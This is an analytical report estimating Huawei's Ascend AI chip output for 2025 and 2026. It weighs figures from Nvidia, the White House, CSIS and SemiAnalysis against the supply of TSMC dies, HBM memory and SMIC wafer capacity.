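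An estimate based on what customers say could also be too low, however. According to Bloomberg, Huawei told customers that it would have 200,000 910Cs to sell by the end of the year. It was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for projects linked to the state, so an estimate based only on buyers would have missed about a third of the planned output. The 200,000 figure also matches the Commerce Department's ceiling, which may be a coincidence.

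IDC's total of 812,000 shipments does not separate the 910B from the 910C, so it cannot show which 910C estimate is right. The total would require about 1.11 million dies if it included 300,000 910Cs and 512,000 910Bs, or about 1.47 million if it included 653,000 910Cs and 159,000 910Bs. Huawei could easily have supplied the additional 350,000 dies from its TSMC stock if it had as many left as SemiAnalysis believes. If the stock was much smaller, SMIC would have had to make them.

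## The high estimate: a million chips in 2025 and several million a year after

The highest estimates came from Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell more chips to China, and from the White House as it granted that permission. Nvidia told the US government in 2025 that Huawei would sell a million AI chips that year, about a quarter more than the analysts' 800,000. In December, White House officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026.

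### Nvidia's report to the government

Nvidia gave its figures in a report to the Trump administration. The Wire China, a news magazine covering China's economy, reviewed the report and described it in 2026. Nvidia argued that if it stayed shut out of China, "Huawei production and sales will soar," and that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand." Nvidia gave no timeframe and did not mention the difference in performance between Huawei's chips and its own.

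Nvidia estimated that Huawei had sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. It expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, with production reaching 50,000 a month. It also expected SMIC to be making several million 910Bs, apparently per year, by 2027.

Nvidia cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Reuters and several Wall Street firms, including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, for these figures and did no new modeling, so its report isn't independent support for any of their estimates. The report's range for 2024 runs from the Financial Times figure to SemiAnalysis and Bernstein's figure for the 910B.

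The million for 2025 is harder to trace, since SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 chips and Bernstein 700,000. Nvidia may have used a figure for something else, such as the million 910Cs that CSIS thought Huawei could make from its TSMC dies, or the million chips that SemiAnalysis expected from SMIC if memory supply were not a constraint. It may also have used a bank's unpublished forecast.

IDC later counted about 812,000 chips shipped in China in 2025, roughly 188,000 fewer than Nvidia's figure. Large sales abroad are unlikely to explain the difference, because McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns and operates a data center outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Chips that Huawei kept for its own cloud service could account for part of the difference if IDC didn't count them.

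Nvidia's forecast for the 910C was less extreme than its language about global demand. It forecast 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year, which matches Huawei's own reported plan for 2026. Its forecast of several million 910Bs was bolder, but Nvidia may have meant dies, because SMIC makes dies, not finished chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so three million dies would be enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

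Nvidia's figure for Huawei's stockpile could also be a count of dies rather than chips. The Wire China describes it as 2 to 3 million AI chips made by TSMC, a figure which Nvidia took from Reuters. CSIS and SemiAnalysis give similar numbers, but for dies.

### The White House estimate

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for export there. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) explained the decision, citing one anonymous person familiar with the deliberations. That person said officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 system, and had also concluded that Huawei "would be capable in 2026" of producing a few million 910Cs, which made the decision more urgent.

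The White House did not publicly confirm the number. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg only that the administration was committed to the "dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security.

This estimate and the Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 cover different years, so both could be right, but only if Huawei increased its output at least tenfold in a year. The estimate is also far above what Huawei was reportedly planning. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September that the target for the whole Ascend line was up to 1.6 million dies, including dies already in storage. Three million 910Cs contain 6 million dies, almost four times that target. Huawei had little reason to aim so low if it could make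 more, since according to McGuire it could not meet Chinese demand for the 910C.

John Moolenaar disputed the assessment on December 12, in a letter to Lutnick for the House Select Committee on the CCP. He pointed out that the CloudMatrix384 outperforms the NVL72 only by using more than five times as many chips. He argued that a country's total computing power mattered more, and that China was far behind on that measure. He also cited the foreign parts that TechInsights had found in 910Cs as a reason to doubt that China could make the chip at scale by itself.

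Moolenaar saw another sign of weakness in the 910D, a planned SMIC-made chip that he called a step backward from the 910C. His source was an article on AInvest, an investment website. McGuire's similar argument about the Ascend 950 is better supported because he used Huawei's published product plans.

The letter is more useful as a challenge to the White House's evidence than as a rival estimate, because Moolenaar gave no production figure of his own and did not consider how many 910Cs Huawei could still make from stored parts. He asked Lutnick's team for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence and analysis behind the H200 decision.

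### How output could reach millions

The case for a very high number rests mainly on die supply. CSIS calculated an extreme case in March 2025, after its sources said that SMIC was aiming to make 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of the year. If every wafer carried Ascend dies, SMIC would make 4 million dies a month. At a 20 percent yield, 800,000 of them would work, enough for 400,000 910Cs a month. That is 4.8 million a year, or 3.6 million if a quarter of packages fail.

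CSIS considered such an allocation unlikely, because Huawei also needs wafers for phones, laptops and telecom equipment, and SMIC has other customers. Patel and colleagues think a much smaller allocation would be enough. In their baseline scenario, SMIC allocates at most 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend, which they say is enough for "millions of Ascend die per month." They probably mean per year, since 20,000 wafers can hold only about 1.6 million dies of this size, including defective ones. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would produce 3.8 million good dies a year if each wafer yielded 16, or 7.7 million if each yielded 32.

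Better yields would raise output without new factories. At 20,000 wafers a month, one more good die per wafer adds 240,000 dies a year. CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20 percent as its engineers gained experience and installed more equipment. It did not expect SMIC to match TSMC's best results at 7 nm, which depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that China cannot buy.

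SMIC could also move wafers from phone processors to AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Xiaomi and Oppo, two other Chinese phone companies, can still have their processors made at TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer phone processors without leaving China short of phones. This would hurt Huawei's own phone business, and they also say that small phone processors make better business sense for SMIC while its yields on large dies are poor.

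Huawei may not always have to rely on SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the company is adding two dedicated factories that could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. But industry sources in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* thought that even a drastic increase in output was unlikely to meet all of China's demand for advanced logic chips, let alone the world's.

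### Replies from Heim, Allen and McGuire

Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, told The Wire China that Nvidia's emphasis on the TSMC stockpile weakened its own case. If Huawei could produce that many chips domestically, he asked, "why would they go to TSMC?" This is a good argument about SMIC's abilities in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC made the dies, but a weaker one about 2026, because SMIC has since added equipment and had time to improve.

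Heim also called a stockpile of 2 to 3 million chips "tiny" beside US production, which he put at the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs between January 2025 and the end of 2026. If the stockpile is really 2 to 3 million dies, the ratio of US production to the stockpile is about twice as high.

Gregory Allen, an expert on chip export controls, accused Nvidia of trying to "scare U.S. policymakers." He said that having many chips was "not a synonym for being competitive," because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips are not directly comparable. Allen does not dismiss large numbers out of hand. His CSIS report described how SMIC could supply millions of 910Cs a year, though he thought the necessary allocation unlikely.

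In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs, and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and Nvidia is making more of them. On McGuire's assumptions, even 3 million 910Cs in 2026 would provide less than a tenth of Nvidia's computing power.

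Most of these replies concern how much Huawei's chips matter. They are good answers to Nvidia's claim about global demand, but they don't settle the White House number, because Huawei could be far behind Nvidia in computing power and still make several million chips. Checking that number requires counting the parts that go into the chips.

### What 3 million 910Cs would require

A reasonable reading of "a few million" is 3 million. If 75 percent of packages survive assembly, Huawei would have to start 4 million packages to finish 3 million 910Cs. These would use 8 million good dies and 32 million HBM stacks. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need to process 500,000 wafers a year. Doubling the yield to 32 good dies per wafer would halve that to 250,000 wafers, but Huawei would still need 32 million stacks.

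The table also shows 2 million, the lowest number that could pass for "a few million", and 600,000, the annual rate in Nvidia's report.

| 910Cs finished in a year | Good dies needed | Wafers a month at 16 good dies each | Wafers a month at 32 good dies each | HBM stacks needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600,000 | 1.6 million | 8,300 | 4,200 | 6.4 million |
| 2 million | 5.3 million | 27,800 | 13,900 | 21.3 million |
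| 3 million | 8 million | 41,700 | 20,800 | 32 million |

Supplying enough wafers would be difficult but not impossible. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Making 3 million 910Cs would take over 90 percent of that at the lower yield, leaving almost nothing for phones or other customers, and a little under half at the higher yield. Stored TSMC dies would help, but even if Huawei used none of them before 2026, the full 2.9 million would cover only about a third of the 8 million needed.

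Memory is a much bigger obstacle. The 32 million stacks are about two and a half times the 13 million that Patel and colleagues believe China had acquired in total, and they expected CXMT to add only about 2 million in 2026. Even if Huawei had all 13 million, had used none of them before 2026, and received all of CXMT's output, it could finish only 1.4 million 910Cs, or just under 1.9 million if no package failed. Huawei had already used much of the stockpile, so making a few million 910Cs would have required smuggling on a huge scale or far more Chinese HBM than analysts expected.

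### What factories could make and what Huawei could finish

The White House estimate is easier to understand if officials were thinking about dies. Three months earlier, Patel and colleagues had calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die. They expected it to make about 300,000 at most with only Chinese-made HBM. An official who took the first number without the condition about memory would conclude that Huawei was "capable" of producing a few million. It is unknown whether anyone in the White House did so.

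Even as an estimate of silicon output alone, the 5 million figure is optimistic. It would require over 10 million good dies before any packaging losses. If SMIC gave Ascend 20,000 wafers a month, the highest allocation in the analysts' own baseline, it would need more than 40 good dies from each wafer, a yield above 50 percent. With a lower yield, SMIC would have to allocate far more wafers.

Huawei could finish its spare dies later if it found more memory. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity, but when they wrote, CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its production lines. Huawei can also design chips around other kinds of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs, which probably do not use HBM, and only about 430,000 of them 910Cs.

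A Chinese company deciding whether to buy Nvidia's H200s can consider only finished Huawei chips as an alternative, so the number of dies SMIC could make was the wrong measure of how much competition Nvidia would face in 2026. That number would matter more if the United States relaxed its controls on HBM, as Chinese officials have asked, because Huawei could then turn spare dies into chips much sooner.

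## How many dies TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei needed fewer logic dies from SMIC because it had obtained some from TSMC, so estimating SMIC's production in 2024 and 2025 requires knowing how many TSMC supplied. Published counts range from a little over 2 million dies to nearly 3 million, and neither TSMC nor Huawei has confirmed any of them.

### How the orders came to light

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. But it made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with the cryptocurrency mining machine supplier Bitmain, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In an August letter for the House Select Committee on China (2026), John Moolenaar writes that Sophgo ordered the wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. He adds that under the rules at the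 time, a front company could simply lie to TSMC about what a chip could do and who would use it.

The first public signs that Huawei had TSMC-made dies came in October 2024. On October 18, Fortune (2024) published TSMC's response to a report that US officials were investigating its work with Huawei. Within days, news outlets reported that TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the die matched the design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2025).

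TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US and Taiwanese governments that someone might have diverted one of its chips to a restricted company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 controls took effect and "has never launched the 910B chip," according to the Taipei Times (2024). The latter claim is hard to believe, since several organizations had acquired 910Bs. An unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had reached Huawei, according to CSIS.

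In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI chips made with 7 nm or more advanced processes. In January 2025, it added Sophgo to the trade blacklist that already included Huawei. If Huawei got TSMC-made Ascend dies only through Sophgo, its stock of them stopped growing in late 2024, and it has been using them up since.

Huawei may have had other routes to TSMC. CSIS refers to "shell companies" in the plural, and Moolenaar writes that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues reported a rumor, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company. By September, they believed that TSMC was making Huawei's data center processors and networking chips through shell companies. These are not Ascend dies, so they would not add to the stock, but they suggest that Huawei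 had not lost all access to TSMC.

### The investigation and the foundry rules

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The Commerce Department had taken no public action by then. It usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and value of the suspect transactions and gives the company 30 days to respond. A published letter would be much better evidence of how much TSMC sold than anything now available.

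Moolenaar was still calling the penalty "potential" in August 2026, although Patel and colleagues had written eight days after the Reuters story that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". In its annual report, TSMC acknowledged only that a chip might have been diverted and said it was giving the authorities the information they asked for, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

The US government has tried to close the route that Sophgo used. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is generally known as the foundry rule. Under it, a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, must presume that any logic die it makes with a 16 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip, rather than take the customer's word for what the die is. It must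 also presume that it needs a license to export the die anywhere in the world.

The foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways, which depend largely on whether the bureau has approved the chip's designer. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline for designers seeking approval to December 31. CSIS warned that an approved designer could still be tempted by the revenue to buy dies for Huawei.

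For more than a year, it was also unclear how much of the rule still applied. The worldwide license requirement had first appeared in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Moolenaar worried that foundries might conclude they could again send dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

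A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, should remove most of this doubt. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) announced the rule as a measure against remote access to advanced chips and did not mention foundries, but it also gives them fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer lacks approval. Huawei is therefore less likely to obtain a second stock of dies on the scale of the first, though the rule does not affect the dies it already has.

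### The competing counts

The lowest count, which CSIS published in March 2025, comes from government officials who told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. "More than 2 million" could include a count of 2.9 million, but an official who believed the higher number would probably have said "nearly 3 million".

Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, gave Reuters that higher figure in April, saying that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and that they had "likely" ended up with Huawei. Eight days later, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC had provided 2.9 million dies, and in September they wrote that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million. The September article refers readers to the April one for details, but the April article doesn't show how the number was derived, and the Reuters story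 doesn't explain how Heim reached his.

Later mentions add little new evidence. Moolenaar's letter refers to "millions" of dies but cites the SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues, and Nvidia took its figure from Reuters. At most three sources counted the dies independently: the officials, Heim and SemiAnalysis. Heim and SemiAnalysis may have used the same information, since they published very similar figures close together.

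The counts may also measure slightly different things, since Heim counted the dies TSMC made, while Patel and colleagues counted those Huawei received. When TSMC stopped shipping in October 2024, it may have had finished or half-finished wafers for Sophgo. A count of production would include the dies on those wafers, but Huawei would not be able to use them.

The counts may also differ because one includes defective dies. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei bought wafers, and every wafer has some dies that do not work. They treat all 2.9 million dies as usable, since they convert the whole number into finished chips. But if the 2.9 million came from multiplying the number of wafers by the number of dies on each, a 70 percent yield would leave only about 2 million working dies, and the two main counts could describe the same wafers. This would explain the gap, but there is no direct evidence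 for it.

### Checking the counts against $500 million of wafers

Patel and colleagues also write that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. This gives a rough way to check the number of dies:

**good dies = money spent ÷ price per wafer × dies per wafer × die yield**

CSIS estimates that about 80 dies fit on a wafer. MERICS puts the yield of leading makers of large AI chips at about 60 percent. TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so the table uses three assumed prices centered on $10,000. It also shows results for yields above and below 60 percent.

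| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Good dies at 50 percent yield | Good dies at 60 percent yield | Good dies at 80 percent yield |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 2.5 million | 3.0 million | 4.0 million |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 million | 2.4 million | 3.2 million |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 1.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.7 million |

Both counts are plausible on these assumptions. If a wafer cost $10,000, 2 million good dies would require a yield of 50 percent, and 2.9 million would require about 73 percent. If the yield was 60 percent, Sophgo would have paid $12,000 a wafer to get 2 million good dies, or about $8,300 a wafer to get 2.9 million.

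The estimate depends most on yield and wafer price. At $10,000 a wafer, each 10 percentage points of yield adds 400,000 dies. A price of $12,000 would reduce the number of dies by a sixth. The number of dies per wafer is better known because the die's dimensions are public. If 75 fit instead of 80, the total would fall by about 6 percent.

The higher yields may be more realistic because Huawei can sell dies with a few dead cores, which a yield counting only perfect dies would exclude. But Sophgo was probably a small customer for TSMC and may have paid more per wafer than the largest buyers, in which case the same money would have bought fewer dies.

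The $500 million figure is less certain than it looks because it may not be a separate observation of what Sophgo paid. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a maximum fine of $1 billion would correspond to sales of $500 million. Tom's Hardware made this connection, noting that the size of the fine seemed to indicate how many chips Huawei had obtained. Patel and colleagues mention both amounts together and may have calculated one from the other.

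A fine is also a poor measure of sales, because regulators often ask for less than the maximum. In 2023, the American company Seagate paid $300 million, less than a seventh of the maximum, for shipping more than $1.1 billion of hard disk drives to Huawei. If TSMC's possible penalty were also below the maximum, its sales to Sophgo would have been more than $500 million. Reuters' sources also put the possible penalty at "$1 billion or more", so $500 million is better understood as a minimum. At $10,000 a wafer and a 60 percent yield, sales of $600 million would mean 2.9 million good dies.

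The check therefore mildly supports the higher count and rules out very different ones. A stock of half a million dies would mean Sophgo paid about $1,000 per good die, while a stock of 2.9 million would mean it paid about $170.

### What the teardowns show about the logic dies

TechInsights found TSMC dies in a 910B it tore down in 2024 and in several 910Cs it tore down in October 2025. Patel and colleagues had concluded from earlier samples that TSMC made the "vast majority" of the dies in both products.

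The teardowns show that TSMC dies went into both products and that Huawei was still selling chips with them long after TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. They also make it unlikely that most of the chips sold by then had SMIC dies. If half of all 910Cs had contained SMIC dies, the chance of finding only TSMC dies in five randomly chosen chips would have been about 3 percent.

But a handful of chips can't rule out that a smaller share of 910Cs had SMIC dies. If a third did, five random samples would all contain TSMC dies about 13 percent of the time. A third of the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025 is about 218,000 chips, slightly more than the Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000. So five samples couldn't rule out even the level of SMIC production that the Commerce figure may describe.

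The samples were not random either. Chips from one seller or one server probably come from the same production batch, in which case five of them provide little more information than one. Huawei may also sell chips with SMIC dies to different customers, or keep them for its own use.

Timing could also bias the results. A chip TechInsights reported on in October 2025 must have left the factory some time earlier, and a wafer takes about five months to become a finished chip. The samples therefore show little about wafers SMIC started in the spring and summer of 2025, when its output was supposed to be growing fast. The teardowns are good evidence that SMIC was a minor supplier for the chips sold up to early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the year.

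### Dies in and dies out

A better test is to compare the stock with the number of dies Huawei used. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei used about 2.7 million dies for the chips it finished in 2024 and 2025, assuming 75 percent of packages survived assembly.

The table compares this with two lower estimates for 2025. All three rows use the same packaging yield and the SemiAnalysis figures for 2024, which imply about 557,000 dies.

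| Estimate for 2025 | Dies in chips, 2024 and 2025 | Dies used, with packaging losses | Left over from 2.9 million | Shortfall if the stock was 2 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patel and colleagues | 2.02 million | 2.69 million | 0.21 million | 0.69 million |
| Epoch AI | 1.96 million | 2.61 million | 0.29 million | 0.61 million |
| Bernstein | 1.61 million | 2.14 million | 0.76 million | 0.14 million |

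With 2.9 million dies from TSMC, Huawei could have made every chip in all three estimates without any dies from SMIC. An analyst who assumed that Huawei's total output came from Chinese factories could therefore greatly overestimate SMIC's production.

If the stock of TSMC dies was only 2 million, SMIC must have supplied up to 690,000 good dies over the two years, more than the 533,000 Huawei would need to finish 200,000 910Cs. It would then be harder to reconcile the SemiAnalysis total with the idea that Commerce was counting only chips with SMIC dies, though some of the 690,000 could date from 2024. A stock of about 2.2 million, which still fits the officials' "more than 2 million", would remove this difficulty, because SMIC would have had to supply only about 530,000.

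Packaging yield also affects whether the TSMC dies would have been enough. At 80 percent, the rate Epoch AI assumes, the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would use about 2.5 million dies, leaving nearly 400,000 of the larger stock of 2.9 million. At 60 percent, they would use almost 3.4 million, so SMIC would have had to provide around half a million even with that stock. Any 910Bs that Huawei made with TSMC dies in 2023 would also have left fewer for later chips.

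These figures are the minimum number of dies SMIC must have supplied for Huawei to finish a given number of chips. SMIC could have made far more that Huawei stored.

### Whether SMIC made large numbers too

Patel and colleagues believe it did. Their 2025 forecast for SMIC comes to about 2.5 million dies if taken literally, though they may have meant about 1.5 million. Yet they say Huawei needed its TSMC-made dies that year.

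Both claims can be true if most of SMIC's dies went into storage because Huawei lacked the memory to use them. But the stockpile would have grown quickly. If Huawei started with 2.9 million TSMC dies, got 1.5 million from SMIC and used 2.7 million, it would have had 1.7 million left at the end of 2025. If it got 2.5 million from SMIC, it would have had 2.7 million left, almost as many as it got from TSMC.

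Such a large reserve is hard to reconcile with the 2026 target Bloomberg reported, which was at most 1.6 million dies, including stored ones. If Huawei was going to start the year with 1.7 million spare dies, it could have met that target without any new wafers from SMIC. Huawei might have set a low target because it expected a memory shortage, but then it would have had little reason to keep SMIC making Ascend dies at such a pace. Bloomberg's sources may also have known about only part of the stock.

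Another figure in the SemiAnalysis article implies a much smaller contribution from SMIC. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 with enough memory, only 370,000 more than it expected Huawei to finish. If all the extra chips were 910Cs, Huawei would have used about 2.9 million dies that year, allowing for packaging losses. It would have started the year with about 2.2 million TSMC dies, so SMIC would have had to supply about 770,000. If the extra chips were all 910Bs, SMIC would have had to supply only about 280,000.

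This calculation assumes a 75 percent packaging yield and that Huawei would have used every TSMC die by the end of the year. If Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would keep some for 2026, their figure for SMIC would be higher. Even so, 280,000 to 770,000 is far below the 1.5 million or more in their separate SMIC forecast and closer to what the Commerce ceiling would require.

### When the stock runs out

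In April 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated how many chips all 2.9 million TSMC dies would make "across 2024 and 2025", which suggests that Huawei would use up the dies by the end of 2025. In September, they moved the date to early June 2026 at the latest.

The later date is consistent with their lower chip estimates. The April article allowed for 1.85 million chips over the two years, whereas the September figures add up to about 1.31 million. At that slower rate, Huawei's dies would last longer.

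The September forecast also gives a rough idea of how many SMIC dies Huawei was putting into its chips. Its upper figure for 2026 is 300,000 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 75 percent, these would take around 67,000 dies a month, or about 350,000 by early June. Adding the 2.7 million dies used in 2024 and 2025 gives about 3.04 million, only 140,000 more than the TSMC stock. At a yield of 80 percent, the total would be about 2.85 million, and the TSMC dies would cover all of it.

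If the stock of TSMC dies ran out in June 2026, SMIC would therefore have supplied few of the dies in Huawei's finished chips up to then. If Huawei had used a million SMIC dies by that date, it would still have had around 860,000 TSMC dies left, assuming the 75 percent yield. The forecast is consistent with high SMIC output only if Huawei used its TSMC dies first and stored nearly everything SMIC made. With a lower packaging yield or faster production in early 2026, SMIC could have supplied more of the dies in the finished chips.

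Huawei could reasonably have used the TSMC dies first if they were more reliable or faster than SMIC's. That would explain why the teardowns found only TSMC dies, but so would very low production at SMIC. Because the teardowns can't distinguish between these explanations, an estimate of SMIC's output has to start from how many wafers its factories could process, how many of those wafers went to Ascend, and how many good dies each one produced.

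## How many wafers SMIC can give to Ascend

SMIC reports capacity and sales for the whole company, not for each manufacturing process, so outsiders have to estimate how many 7 nm-class wafers it can make. Their estimates for around the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 70,000 wafers a month. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on the same lines, so Ascend gets only part of that total, and the size of its share is even less certain.

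### How outsiders estimate capacity

SMIC's financial results are of little help in estimating how many wafers go to Ascend. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that rate also covers factories that make older kinds of chips. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited AI-related demand for better sales than the company had expected. The products he named were power, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Even SMIC's AI-related sales are therefore a poor guide to Ascend production.

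Analysts instead start with SMIC's equipment. A production line needs lithography machines to print patterns, and other machines to deposit materials, etch them and inspect the result. Its capacity depends on whichever type is scarcest. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. But it was making only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, because it was short of American machines for the other steps.

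Huawei then helped SMIC get the missing machines, according to CSIS's sources. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment after telling the suppliers that they would use it only for older kinds of chips. They had more than they needed and sold some to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. SMIC got more equipment from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. The sources therefore expected SMIC to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year.

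Floor space was the next limit. SMIC has two advanced factories in Shanghai, SN1 and SN2, and has said publicly that together they can make at most 85,000 wafers a month. An even split would give SN2, where SMIC makes its 7 nm chips, about 42,500. CSIS did not know whether SMIC had found a way to fit more production into SN2 or planned to make 7 nm chips at SN1 too.

Companies can buy equipment long before they use it in production. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American export controls months later, if at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of machines. In early 2026, Zhao told investors that SMIC had bought key equipment in advance but might not be able to form production lines with it that year because it lacked the supporting equipment (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in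 two years*).

### Why older lithography machines limit output

SMIC prints its 7 nm-class chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines because it cannot buy the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) ones. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, so it cannot print the finest lines in a single exposure. The closest spacing it can print that way is about 80 nm, measured from the center of one line to the center of the next.

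To get finer lines, engineers print a coarse pattern, coat it with a thin film, and etch away everything except the film on the sides of each line. Each printed line leaves two thinner ones, about 40 nm apart. Repeating the coating and etching turns each printed line into four. Trimming the lines takes further exposures. These steps send each wafer back through machines that could be processing another, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a month. They also take a lot of time on etching and deposition machines, which were among the machines SMIC lacked in 2024.

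The problem gets worse with each new version of the process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, the successor to N+2. The lines in the lowest wiring layer are 32.5 nm apart, which suggests that SMIC had to quadruple the pattern. On N+2 they are about 40 nm apart, which doubling can achieve.

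An N+3 wafer therefore probably takes more machine time than an N+2 wafer. If the number of passes through the busiest machines rose from 40 to 50, for example, a line that could make 20,000 wafers a month would make only 16,000. This affects forecasts for 2026 because Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the dies for the Ascend 950 on N+3.

### What the published figures count

Patel and colleagues' figure of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 covers 7 nm and below. They expect it to rise to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these estimates conservative.

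Triolo (2026) gives a higher estimate in *Innovation under Pressure*, a study of China's chip industry. He believes SMIC has enough DUV machines for about 70,000 wafers a month, split evenly between SN1 and SN2. He avoids SemiAnalysis's data because he thinks the firm's stake in showing that export controls work leads it to understate what China can do. His own figure comes from conversations with industry observers, so it is no easier to check.

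Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number in February 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at about 7 nm or better and aimed to reach 100,000 within one or two years.

| Source | Date the figure applies to | Wafers a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
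| CSIS | Early 2025 | 20,000 | SMIC's production at 7 nm |
| CSIS | End of 2025 | 50,000 | SMIC's target at 7 nm |
| Patel and colleagues | End of 2025 | 45,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below |
| Triolo | Early 2026 | 70,000 | What SMIC's DUV machines could support at 7 nm and below |
| Nikkei, reported by TrendForce | February 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's production at about 7 nm and 5 nm |

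The figures from Nikkei and SemiAnalysis are hard to reconcile. If SMIC had working lines for 45,000 wafers a month and was making fewer than 20,000, more than half of its advanced capacity was idle during a severe shortage. More likely, one figure is wrong, or the 45,000 includes machines that were not yet part of complete lines. Nikkei's sources may also have given an old number, since CSIS had reported about the same level a year earlier.

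SMIC's expansion plans provide a rough check on estimates of its 7 nm capacity. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double that capacity in 2026. Zhao later said SMIC would add about 40,000 wafers a month that year across all its processes. Doubling 7 nm capacity from 20,000 wafers a month would use half of that increase, but doubling it from 45,000 would require more than the whole increase unless SMIC also converted older lines. If both plans are accurate, SMIC probably started 2026 with 7 nm capacity well under 45,000 wafers a month.

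Triolo's figure may be too high for a different reason. He treats both Shanghai factories as 7 nm plants, but CSIS says SN1 mainly makes 14 nm chips. If CSIS is right, about half of his 70,000 is not 7 nm capacity.

Estimates from the bank UBS cover a still broader category, which Tom's Hardware takes to include processes as old as 28 nm. It quotes UBS as putting the "capacity expansion" of China's advanced factories at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026. UBS more likely meant the amount added each year, although the article treats the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity. UBS also mentions a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Two years of additions would bring the total to at least 80,000 by the end of 2026, which makes the target plausible. If the total were only 50,000 to 60,000 by then, China would have to nearly triple it in a year.

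A reasonable range for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity at the end of 2025 seems to be 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. The expansion plans make the lower part of that range more likely.

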